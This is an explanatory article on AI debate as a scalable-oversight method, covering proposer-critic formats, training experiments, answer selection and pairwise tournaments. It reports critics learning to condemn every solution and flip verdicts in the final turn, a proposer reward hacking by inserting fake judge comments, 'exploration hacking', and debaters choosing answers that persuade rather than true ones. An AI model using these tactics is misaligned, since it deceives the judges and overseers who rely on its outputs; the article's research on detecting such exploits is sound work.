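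In an online discussion of the study, another researcher objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer isn't really an adversary. He thought the setup looked like a more elaborate grader, whereas scalable oversight needs tests in which a model tries to win with a false claim. He also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because judges that balance their verdicts score higher on it, even if they are guessing.

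The researchers agreed that their format was collaborative. They chose it to compare it fairly with a consultant that argues for its own answer, without forcing any model to defend something it thinks is false. They said they wanted to train models under both collaborative and zero-sum rules. Until they do, the results show only that an independent critic can help a weak judge, not that the format can withstand a proposer and critic trained to exploit that judge.

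They accepted the point about macro-F1 and checked how much it mattered. For the larger Qwen pairing, judges that guessed at random but accepted solutions as often as the real judges did would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy. That difference accounts for only about 1 point of the 14-point improvement. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus, so the improvement doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

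## Generating the answer in a separate stage

In a two-stage design, a proposer first writes one or more answers, and a critic then attacks each answer in its own debate. The judge scores each answer with either a yes-or-no verdict or a probability that the answer is correct.

Developers can use these scores to choose among several answers from the proposer, keeping the one that scores highest. They can also use the scores to train the proposer to give high-scoring answers more often. In their May 2026 experiment, Elasky and colleagues measured how well the judge scored the solutions, but did not use the scores for either purpose.

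### Coverage

Suppose the proposer has a probability p of giving the correct answer on each attempt. If its attempts are independent, all n of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example with four answers, a proposer that names A 10% of the time has a coverage of 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty. If it names A only 1% of the time, fifty attempts give a coverage of 39.5%.

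The final answer can't be right more often than the proposer includes a correct answer among its candidates. If each of ten answers independently has a probability p = 10% of being correct, all ten will be wrong 35% of the time. The judge can then reject them all, but has no correct answer to select.

The formula overestimates coverage if p varies between questions and we use the average. Suppose the proposer is right 20% of the time on half of the questions and never right on the other half. Its average is 10%, so the formula predicts 65% coverage after ten attempts. The actual coverage is 45%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Repeated attempts by one model can't fix a mistake it always makes, just as two debaters who give identical answers can't correct each other.

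High coverage doesn't guarantee a correct final answer either. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If 10 of every 100 proposals are correct, the judge will accept 9 of those 10, but also 9 of the 90 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore correct only half the time, however many attempts the proposer makes. To do better, the judge has to rank the answers it accepts.

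Coverage matters during training too, because training can only reinforce answers that the proposer gives. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same question. If p is 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. However, training on easier questions may raise p on harder ones, which can't happen if the developer only selects among the proposer's answers.

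A model might also avoid proposing certain answers on purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) discusses "exploration hacking", in which debaters don't try some highly rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Its safety argument therefore assumes an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward.

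### Why proposal accuracy matters more than judge accuracy

If developers use only the proposer's first answer after training, the critic and the judge matter only for their effect on that answer. In a post about their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as training produces a proposer that gives correct answers.

A judge that is often wrong can still train a proposer well. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is 80% accurate, but every proposal gets the same reward, so the proposer learns nothing. A second judge accepts 30% of the correct proposals and 10% of the wrong ones. It is only 42% accurate, but correct proposals are three times as likely as wrong ones to earn a reward, so training makes the proposer more likely to produce them.

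Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first study of debate in 2026, also argues that the judge's scores only need to be informative on average. But such scores can still be dangerously wrong for some kinds of answers. If the second judge accepts 60% of wrong answers written in a particular style, a proposer that discovers this style will get more reward by using it than by being correct.

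*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* assigned the debaters their positions, so its 4-point gain was in judge accuracy alone.

Judge accuracy still matters if developers also want to use debates to catch mistakes after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest running such debates occasionally, but only with models already trained to debate, because two misaligned models could otherwise cooperate to fool the judge.

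### Training on competition mathematics

Wells, Velja and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic with reinforcement learning in 2026. In the shorter version of their format, "propose-critique-decide", the judge decides after one critique. In the longer version, the proposer replies to the critic and the critic then gives a final response.

The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both debaters, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Training updated only the debaters. Each training step used 64 problems with eight debates per problem, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

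The researchers compared the two debate formats with two ways of training a proposer without a critic. In the first, called consultancy, the proposer's reward came from the judge alone. They expected this method to perform worst, because a weak judge would give unreliable rewards. The second based rewards on the answer key, and they expected it to perform best.

Proposal accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four cases. With the Llama judge, both debate formats fell between the floor and the ceiling, as expected. With the Qwen judge, the four methods gave similar results. That judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its accuracy.

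But the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps of the longer format, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the Qwen judge. In the transcripts, the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In the longer format, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then call the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

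Wells and colleagues blame the critic's incentives and the speaking order. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, is not penalised for unfounded criticism, and speaks last in both formats. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the format reliable or just lead the critic to find other tricks.

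One likely reason the proposer kept improving while the judge got worse is that training compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If the critic's harsh language lowered all eight rewards equally, the differences between them stayed the same. A correct solution could still earn more than a wrong one, even if the judge would probably reject both.

These results are weak evidence that debate is the better training method. The published curves come from a single random seed, although the researchers say their other runs were consistent. They also worked harder on the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and didn't test an untrained critic. They make no claim about which method works best.

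Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to fit a solution within that limit.

### A harder test with a restricted critic

Kenton and colleagues published their own training experiment in August 2026, using harder mathematics problems that left more room for improvement. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The proposer solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

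They first trained the proposer on the judge's scores without a critic. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards by exploiting mistakes in how it is scored. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

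With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak proposal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. This figure is imprecise because the gap is under five points and the answer-key result comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

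They got this result only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate, and caused the proposer's accuracy to collapse. We would expect this collapse if the judge rejected nearly every solution, because correct and wrong solutions would then earn almost the same reward.

The word limit didn't make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded whenever the judge rejected one, so late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold text and capital letters for emphasis. A word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In their October 2026 summary of these experiments, Carro and colleagues describe preventing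 debaters from exploiting the judge as an open problem.

Letting the proposer rebut the critic helped only when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. When this judge also saw a rebuttal, it remained more reliable, and the proposer reached nearly the same accuracy as with the normal judge and a single critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from later speeches when they tested debate without training.

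In another test, the judge saw two solutions side by side and picked the one it preferred, with no critic. The proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to accept a wrong one.

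They also used the answer key to train two versions of the critic, to test how well it could do if it knew the truth during training. One was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions and the other for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. The first learned to classify solutions well, but the second made slow progress at convincing the judge. A critic that can recognise a mistake may still fail to produce a useful score, either because the judge is too inconsistent to learn from or because it won't change its verdict.

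### Selecting answers without training

Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without changing the models. It generated many solutions and critiques, then calculated which solutions would win as the proposer and the critic each became more selective. This let it adjust the two separately, which is difficult during training because both keep changing.

For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions. The critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and some tests added 20 rebuttals to each critique. The score was the judge's probability of answering "yes", relative to "no", when asked whether the solution was correct.

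Best-of-n selection means drawing n solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. The researchers calculated the result directly instead of repeating the draw many times. If N solutions have ranks from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest score), and the draws can repeat, the chance of selecting the solution with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above r. The second is the chance that they all rank below r, which is subtracted because the solution at rank r would then not have been drawn. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% if the proposer picks one at random. The chance of selecting one of the top ten is 89%.

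For debate, the researchers start with the critiques. For each solution, they apply the same formula with the ranking reversed, so that a more selective critic favours critiques that lower the judge's score. The solution's value is the average score under this selection. They then rank the solutions by value and apply the formula again. Proposal accuracy is the total selection probability of the correct solutions.

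With unlimited selection on both sides, this becomes

max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)]

where J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after critique c. The proposer wants the answer that best survives its strongest critique. This is a version of Irving and colleagues' formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) with scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

An example with invented scores shows what a critic can change.

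| Solution | Score with no critique | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Average after critique | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Without a critic, the proposer would select the wrong solution. An average critique is enough to put the correct one ahead. Choosing the strongest critique widens that lead but doesn't change which solution wins.

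### What the critic and the rebuttal added

The main study used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles), and miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that a computer can check). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater, and the judges were three weaker models that anyone can download.

The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts (more than 5% but no more than 60%). This makes coverage high, because a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem will produce at least one correct solution in 50 attempts 99.9% of the time. The study therefore tests whether debate can pick out a correct answer, and leaves aside questions the model never gets right.

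Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell as the proposer became more selective, even though the judge's scores rose. The proposer was picking solutions that the judge scored highly for reasons other than correctness.

Adding a critic generally improved proposal accuracy and removed this problem on the programming tasks. A rebuttal helped further on the programming tasks and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

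To check whether the benefit came simply from the extra text, the researchers also gave the proposer a larger thinking budget, equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

Making the critic more selective had no detectable effect on proposal accuracy overall. The same was true of rebuttals. A small improvement could have gone undetected, because the estimates become noisier as they rely on fewer critiques. The questions may also have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter.

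In a follow-up to the study, a researcher separately measured the effects of averaging the judge's score over more critiques and selecting the strongest critique. Averaging helped a lot, but selection did little except on programming problems with rebuttals. As in the invented example, ordinary critiques may be enough to expose most of the wrong solutions that the judge rates highly.

Critic selection helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the stronger critiques contained numerical counterexamples. On one problem it made the results worse, because even the strongest critic couldn't find a valid counterexample.

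In one of the apparent successes, the judge was right that the program was wrong but relied on a counterexample that contained an error. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique checked a star with two arms of length one and wrongly agreed with the program's answer of 6, and the judge's score was 0.59. A stronger critique incorrectly gave the answer as 4, and the score fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, since it takes one step to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other.

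The critics had no private space to reason, which may have weakened them. They often announced several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge might no longer believe them. The researchers omitted private reasoning to save money, but a question with rebuttals still required about 52,500 responses from the debaters and cost roughly $500.

### RLAC and criticism that can be checked

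Long answers are harder to score because they can go wrong in many places. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a proposer to write biographies and computer programs. A critic picks one thing likely to be wrong, such as a birth date or an input that the program can't handle. An external tool then checks it, using Wikipedia for biographies and test results for programs.

If the critic has found a real mistake, it gets a reward of 1 and the proposer gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The critic needs to find only one flaw, as in a debate about whether an answer is correct. The ideal result is

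max over proposers of [min over critics of the average of R(a, c)]

where R(a, c) is 1 if answer a passes check c and 0 if it fails. A perfect critic always finds a failed check if one exists, so the proposer can guarantee a reward only by writing an answer with no mistakes.

Wu and colleagues compared this, on eight-sentence biographies, with a method that checks every fact. Both started from Qwen3-8B, which got 65.3% of its facts right.

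| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share of facts correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC produced slightly more accurate biographies with less than a fifth of the checks. The biographies still contained three wrong facts on average, so the proposer was far from the ideal result. On programming benchmarks, RLAC raised the average score of an instruction-trained Qwen model from 55.1 to 56.6. The best competing method scored 55.9 and used about eleven times as many training problems.

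In RLAC, unlike in AI debate, a tool checks the critic's claim, so the critic doesn't have to persuade a judge. Strong language can't help the critic if the check shows that the disputed fact is correct. But such a tool is often unavailable for the questions debate is meant to answer. When Wu and colleagues replaced the results of the checks with random ones, the smaller Qwen3-4B model ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

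Unlike Arcadia Alignment, Wu and colleagues found that improving the critic was important. On programming tasks, the rate at which an untrained critic found real mistakes fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the proposer learned to avoid its usual criticisms, while a trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. On biographies, a proposer trained against an untrained critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but only because it wrote fewer facts. It included 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 when the critic was also trained.

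Kenton and colleagues also report that, in preliminary runs, debate with untrained critics did no better than training with the judge alone. Training itself may explain the difference from Arcadia's result. A proposer that trains for many rounds can learn what a fixed critic misses and exploit it on every question. Best-of-n selection treats each question separately and can only choose from answers the original model already gives, so the proposer cannot learn this.

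## Eliminating answers in pairwise tournaments

A developer with several candidate answers can also run a tournament between them. In each match, two models debate two of the answers and the judge picks one. The judge never compares more than two answers at a time, and nobody needs an answer key. But each match is another chance for the judge to make a mistake, and the winner can depend on which answers are paired first.

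### Three formats

A single-elimination tournament holds debates between pairs of answers, drops the losers, and pairs the winners again until one answer is left. Each debate removes one answer, so N answers take N − 1 debates.

In a one-at-a-time challenge, the first two answers on a list meet, the winner meets the third, and so on. This also takes N − 1 debates, but they must run one after another, whereas single elimination can run all the debates in a round at once.

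In a round robin, every answer meets every other answer, and the one with the most wins is the result.

| Answers | Single elimination | One-at-a-time challenge | Round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | N − 1 | N − 1 | N(N − 1)/2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 16 | 15 | 15 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 999 | 499,500 |

Elasky and colleagues paid $1.55 for a full debate between Opus models. At that price, a single-elimination tournament among 16 answers would cost about $23, and a round robin would cost about $186.

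If every candidate answer is wrong, each of these formats still produces a winner. Irving and colleagues' two-move game avoids the tournament, but only if the second debater can find the strongest rival answer by itself.

### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose only one of the N answers is correct and it wins each match with probability p. In single elimination, it has to win log₂ N matches in a row, so

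P(correct answer wins) = p^(log₂ N)

With 16 answers and p = 0.9, the correct answer wins the tournament with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With 1,024 answers, the probability is 35%. For the correct answer to win a 16-answer tournament 95% of the time, the judge would have to be right in 98.7% of that answer's matches.

In a one-at-a-time challenge, the result depends heavily on the order of the list. If the correct answer comes first among 16, it must win 15 matches to survive, which happens 21% of the time. If it comes last, it plays only once and wins 90% of the time. The average over all positions is 46%, compared with 66% for single elimination, which uses the same number of debates.

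The formula is probably too optimistic, because p should fall from round to round. The correct answer plays at most 4 of the 15 matches, so at least 11 pit two wrong answers against each other. The wrong answers that survive these matches are mostly the ones the judge finds most persuasive, and the correct answer has to beat one of them in the final to win.

### Four answers, three brackets

The example with four answers shows this effect. Four answers can form three different brackets, depending on which one A meets first. If A meets D, then B meets C in the other match and wins two times in three. A's chance of winning the tournament is therefore

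0.9 × (2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.75) = 58.5%

Answer A wins its first match 90% of the time but its second only 65%. The table also shows what happens if the judge gives three independent verdicts per match and the majority decides.

| First-round matches | A wins, one verdict per match | A wins, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 47.3% | 56.0% |
| A–C and B–D | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| A–D and B–C | 58.5% | 67.9% |
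| Average | 51.3% | 60.0% |

A does best when it meets D first because C may then eliminate B, A's strongest rival. In the other two brackets, A does about as well as when the judge chooses from the full list (47%).

A round robin takes six debates instead of three. If it breaks ties at random, A wins 51.3% of the time, exactly the average for the three brackets. In this example, the extra debates remove the effect of the bracket draw but don't make the correct answer more likely to win. In a one-at-a-time challenge, A wins 40.5% of the time if it debates first and between 65% and 69% if it enters last.

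### Why repeated verdicts may not help

The gains from majority voting in the table depend on the three verdicts being independent. If the judge keeps making the same mistakes, repetition can lower accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time in half of the matches and 30% of the time in the other half, for an average of 60%. The majority of three verdicts will be right 97.2% of the time in the easier half and 21.6% in the harder half, so the average falls to 59.4%. With many verdicts per match, the average approaches 50%, because the majority is almost always right in the easier half and almost always wrong in the harder half. Running a new debate for each verdict may help if the debaters find different arguments, but it takes more compute than having the judge reread the same transcript.

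Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested repeated verdicts in single-elimination tournaments. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a weaker model judged them in pairs. The judge read only the problem and the two solutions, with no arguments from debaters. The table shows accuracy when GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions and GPT-5-mini judged them.

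| Problems | One general verdict | Five general verdicts | Five verdicts on different aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 66.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT (harder competition mathematics) | 28.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Legal chess moves | 59.3% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

Asking the same general question five times added at most about 3 percentage points. Asking five different questions, such as whether the logic was sound or the calculations contained errors, added a further 4 to 13 points. We would expect this if the general verdicts shared their mistakes, although some of the specific questions may have been better prompts.

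Using several judges can fail in the same way if they confer before voting. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate among six model judges raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 55.4% to 95.3%. The analysis covers only about half of the original cases because it dropped any case where a judge's response was unreadable. Even so, a developer who wants independent votes should collect them before the judges see each other's opinions.

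### Cycles

A judge's preferences can form a cycle, as with Alaska, Bali and Hawaii. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the winner depends on the bracket. One of the three answers has to sit out the first match, and that answer wins the tournament. For example, if the first match is A against B, A wins and then loses to C.

The same thing happens if a fourth answer, D, loses to all three. Whichever of A, B and C faces D in the first round wins the tournament, because the other two face each other and the one it can beat advances. In a round robin, A, B and C would each have two wins, so the developer could see that the judge had no clear favourite.

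A cycle can also appear by chance. The judge in the original four-answer example prefers A to B and both to C, but if it gives only one verdict on each pair of these three answers, the verdicts form a cycle 20% of the time. Collecting more verdicts on each pair would make this less likely, but it would not remove a cycle in the judge's actual preferences.

Guan and Du checked every set of three solutions and found that the judges' preferences were free of cycles in 89% to 98% of them, depending on the model and the question. Verdicts decided by coin toss would be free of cycles 75% of the time, so these rates are less impressive than they sound.

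### Fixing a tournament

Anyone who knows how each match would turn out may be able to choose the winner by arranging the bracket. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (2015) defines the tournament fixing problem as determining, given the winner of every possible match, whether some bracket makes a particular player the champion. Virginia Vassilevska Williams studied this problem in *Fixing a Tournament* (2010).

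An answer has to beat only four others to win a bracket of 16. It could therefore win even if it would lose to the remaining 11, provided the bracket is arranged so that other answers eliminate those 11 first.

Finding such a bracket can be hard when there are many players. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) proves that the problem is NP-complete even if the bracket has to obey seeding rules, which in sport keep the top players apart in the early rounds. No known method is therefore fast in every case. This difficulty offers little protection for a short list of answers, though. Eight answers have only 315 possible brackets, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

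Developers can prevent this kind of manipulation by drawing the bracket at random after the debaters have committed to their answers. But luck would still affect the result. In the four-answer example, A's chance of winning would be 47% or 59%, depending on the draw.

### How many verdicts are enough

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied a version of this problem in *Computing with Noisy Information*. They asked how many comparisons it takes to find the largest of N numbers when some comparisons give the wrong result. They assumed that errors are independent and that each comparison is right with at least some fixed probability above 50%.

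Repeating every comparison until a mistake anywhere in the tournament is unlikely takes a total number of comparisons proportional to N log(N/Q), where Q is the acceptable chance of failure. Feige and colleagues showed that a number proportional to N log(1/Q) is enough. One of their methods compares each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on. The extra comparisons add little to the total because few pairs are left in the later rounds.

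Suppose there are 1,024 answers and each verdict is right 90% of the time. If every match gets three verdicts, the judge gives 3,069 in total and the best answer wins 75% of the time. The increasing schedule raises this to 86% with 3,049 verdicts.

Assuming a fixed minimum accuracy doesn't suit answers that are almost equally persuasive. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) let the odds differ from pair to pair and look for an answer close to the best. They assume instead that if the judge favours A over B and B over C, it favours A over C by at least the larger of those two margins and at most their sum. The four-answer example meets both conditions, but a judge whose preferences form a cycle does not.

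### When more candidates help

Adding wrong answers makes a single correct answer less likely to win, but a model that writes more solutions will usually produce more correct ones too. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that the chance of failure can then fall towards zero as the number of solutions grows.

Their proof makes two assumptions about the question. The model must have some chance, p_gen, of writing a correct solution on each independent attempt. The judge must also pick the correct solution with a probability of at least p_comp, which has to be above 50% for *every* pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. If there are N solutions and K independent verdicts per match, then

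P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that no solution is correct, or one minus coverage. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct solution loses to a wrong one in some round (the brackets around log₂ N mean rounding up). With 64 solutions, keeping the second term below 5% takes 15 verdicts per match if the judge is right 90% of the time, but 240 if it is right 60% of the time.

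More candidates can help even if the judge gives only one verdict per match. If a share s of the solutions entering a round is correct on average, and the judge is right with probability p whenever a correct solution meets a wrong one, the share after that round is

s + (2p − 1) × s(1 − s)

Starting from p_gen = 10%, this gives the following results.

| Solutions | Coverage | Correct winner, p = 90% | Correct winner, p = 60% |
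|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 16 | 81% | 65% | 19% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 94% | 26% |
| 1,024 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 43% |

The weaker judge improves very slowly, even when a correct solution is almost certain to be on the list. The calculation also assumes that the solutions are honest attempts, so it no longer holds if a debater floods the list with wrong ones.

A single very persuasive wrong answer breaks the second assumption. Chen and colleagues therefore also analysed a league, in which the solution with the highest average win rate wins. Suppose A loses to B 60% of the time but beats C and D 90% of the time, while B beats C and D only 55% of the time. A's average win rate is 73% and B's is 57%, so A wins the league even though it usually loses to B. But if B also does better than A against C and D, B wins the league.

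In experiments on the knockout and the league, the judges were models that compared solutions without debating them. On GPQA's science questions, a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 improved from 45% with one solution to 55% with a 64-solution knockout. On the questions where the judges seemed to do better than chance, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. The league and the knockout gave similar results.

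Tournaments did better than majority voting for most of the models. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 46% of the time, the wrong answer will almost certainly win a large enough vote. A tournament can still select the correct answer, but only if the judge can recognise it.

### Weaker judges in practice

Guan and Du give more recent evidence of what a weaker judge can do. When a correct solution was paired with a wrong one, the five-aspect vote chose the correct one 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the problems and the model. They also compared several formats on 300 problems where GPT-5.2 had to complete a legal chess move.

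| Selection method | Matches among eight solutions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 0 | 57.3% |
| Single elimination | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss (pairs solutions with similar records) | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination (a solution leaves after two losses) | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round robin | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | 80.0% |

Single elimination achieved more than half of the possible improvement in seven matches. The round robin gained another 5.7 points but needed four times as many matches. A tournament is of little use unless its individual verdicts are good. With one general verdict per match, single elimination had reached only 59.3%, barely better than using a single solution.

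Redrawing the brackets five times changed average accuracy by at most about 4 points. Guan and Du explain that most problems had several correct solutions, so eliminating one through an unlucky draw did little harm. The winner on individual problems could still have changed more often than we would infer from the averages. The bracket would matter more on a hard question with only one correct candidate, as in the four-answer example.

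With 16 solutions, most failures happened because no solution was correct. On HMMT, GPT-5.2 produced no correct solution for 57% of the problems, and the tournament failed to select an available correct one for only 1.1%. Selection was much less reliable on Humanity's Last Exam. At least one solution was correct for about 28% of those questions, but the tournament selected a correct one for only 15%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses with unconvincing explanations.

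The order of the solutions also affected the judge's choice. GPT-5-mini preferred the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions only 32% to 36% of the time. The researchers therefore showed it each pair in both orders and picked a solution at random when its preferences disagreed. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders had little effect on judge accuracy in their debates, so the size of this bias may depend on the judge and the task.

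### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist uses debates to rank research hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which copies of Gemini 2.0 generate hypotheses, review them, compare them in pairs and write improved versions.

Hypotheses stay in the tournament when they lose. Each starts with an Elo rating of 1200, which rises or falls with its results. The system compares the highest-ranked hypotheses in multi-turn debates about their novelty, correctness and testability, and compares the others in a single turn to save computation. It prioritizes matches between similar hypotheses and matches that include new or highly ranked ones. A revised hypothesis enters as a separate competitor, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.

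Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on them. This is weak evidence that the hypotheses got better, because Gemini also judged the matches. The system feeds common criticisms from earlier debates back into later work, so it may partly have learned to write hypotheses that win under this judge.

Gottweis and colleagues therefore checked the ratings on GPQA questions, which have known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions. That result reflects the whole system, including its web searches and revisions, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the debates alone.

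A narrower test compared two ways of prompting the model that ranks hypotheses. The model identified the better of two high-quality ideas more accurately when asked for a scientific debate than when asked for a simple comparison, and it was less biased toward the hypothesis shown second. This is encouraging for debate in tournaments, but the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

Experts also ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models for 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but its lead was small, since four equally good systems would each average 2.5. In laboratory tests on leukaemia cells, three of five proposed drugs inhibited the cells. Specialists had picked these five drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions, so the ranking alone can't explain this result.

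*OmniScientist* (2025) describes a related project in which doctoral students and faculty members vote on pairs of outputs from AI research systems. Their votes determine each system's Elo rating. This avoids having a model judge its own work, but it needs experts who can assess the outputs without help from debaters.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have tested an elimination tournament in which models debate the answers and a weaker judge decides each match. Guan and Du used weaker judges but no debaters. Co-Scientist uses debates, but without a weaker judge or elimination.

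Researchers could run such a test by putting the same candidate answers through the same brackets with and without debate. Small differences in the judge's accuracy would have large effects. With one correct answer among 16, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% per match would raise that answer's chance of winning from 41% to 66%. Debate could also reduce that chance just as sharply by lowering accuracy, since debates between two proposers often made verdicts worse in Elasky and Nakasako's experiment.

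## How debaters can exploit the choice of answer

A debater that is trying to win and can choose its answer will pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. That answer will be true only if the judge's errors don't favour a false one.

In the example with four answers, both debaters settle on A, the judge's favourite. If A and B swap strengths, both settle on B instead, and proposal accuracy drops from 100% to 0%.

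An experiment with assigned positions could easily miss this. If one debater had to defend A and the other a random wrong answer, the swapped judge would still pick A 64% of the time on average. This is because the judge usually picks A over C or D, which a debater with free choice would never name.

The model need not intend to deceive, because training makes winning answers more common whatever the reason they win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found signs of the same tendency without this training. The researchers measured models' opinions on subjective questions, then gave them a judge whose persona disagreed with those opinions. The models tended to prefer the judge's side. They were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions, so siding with the judge may not have been their best strategy. Subjective questions have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether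 a model would also defend a falsehood to please the judge.

Most debate experiments can't reveal this behaviour because the researchers pick the sides. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their debaters not to concede or abandon the statement they had to defend.

### A model of the choice

Kovařík and Carey (2019) analysed how debaters choose their answers mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their model, both debaters know the state of the world and see a question about it. They name their answers at the same time, then take turns making arguments. The judge can check one fact before dividing the reward between them. The outcome is the answer of the debater who receives more, and the debate error is the distance between that outcome and the truth.

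A debate is truth-promoting if every optimal way of playing it leads to a correct outcome, and ε-truth-promoting if the error under optimal play is never more than ε. This has to hold in every possible state of the world, although a weaker version of the definition limits only the average error.

Whether a debate is truth-promoting depends on which answer wins when debaters play well, so a truth-promoting debate can still have an unreliable judge. Unlike the swapped example, the original four-answer example is truth-promoting even though the judge prefers B to A 40% of the time, because neither debater has a reason to name B.

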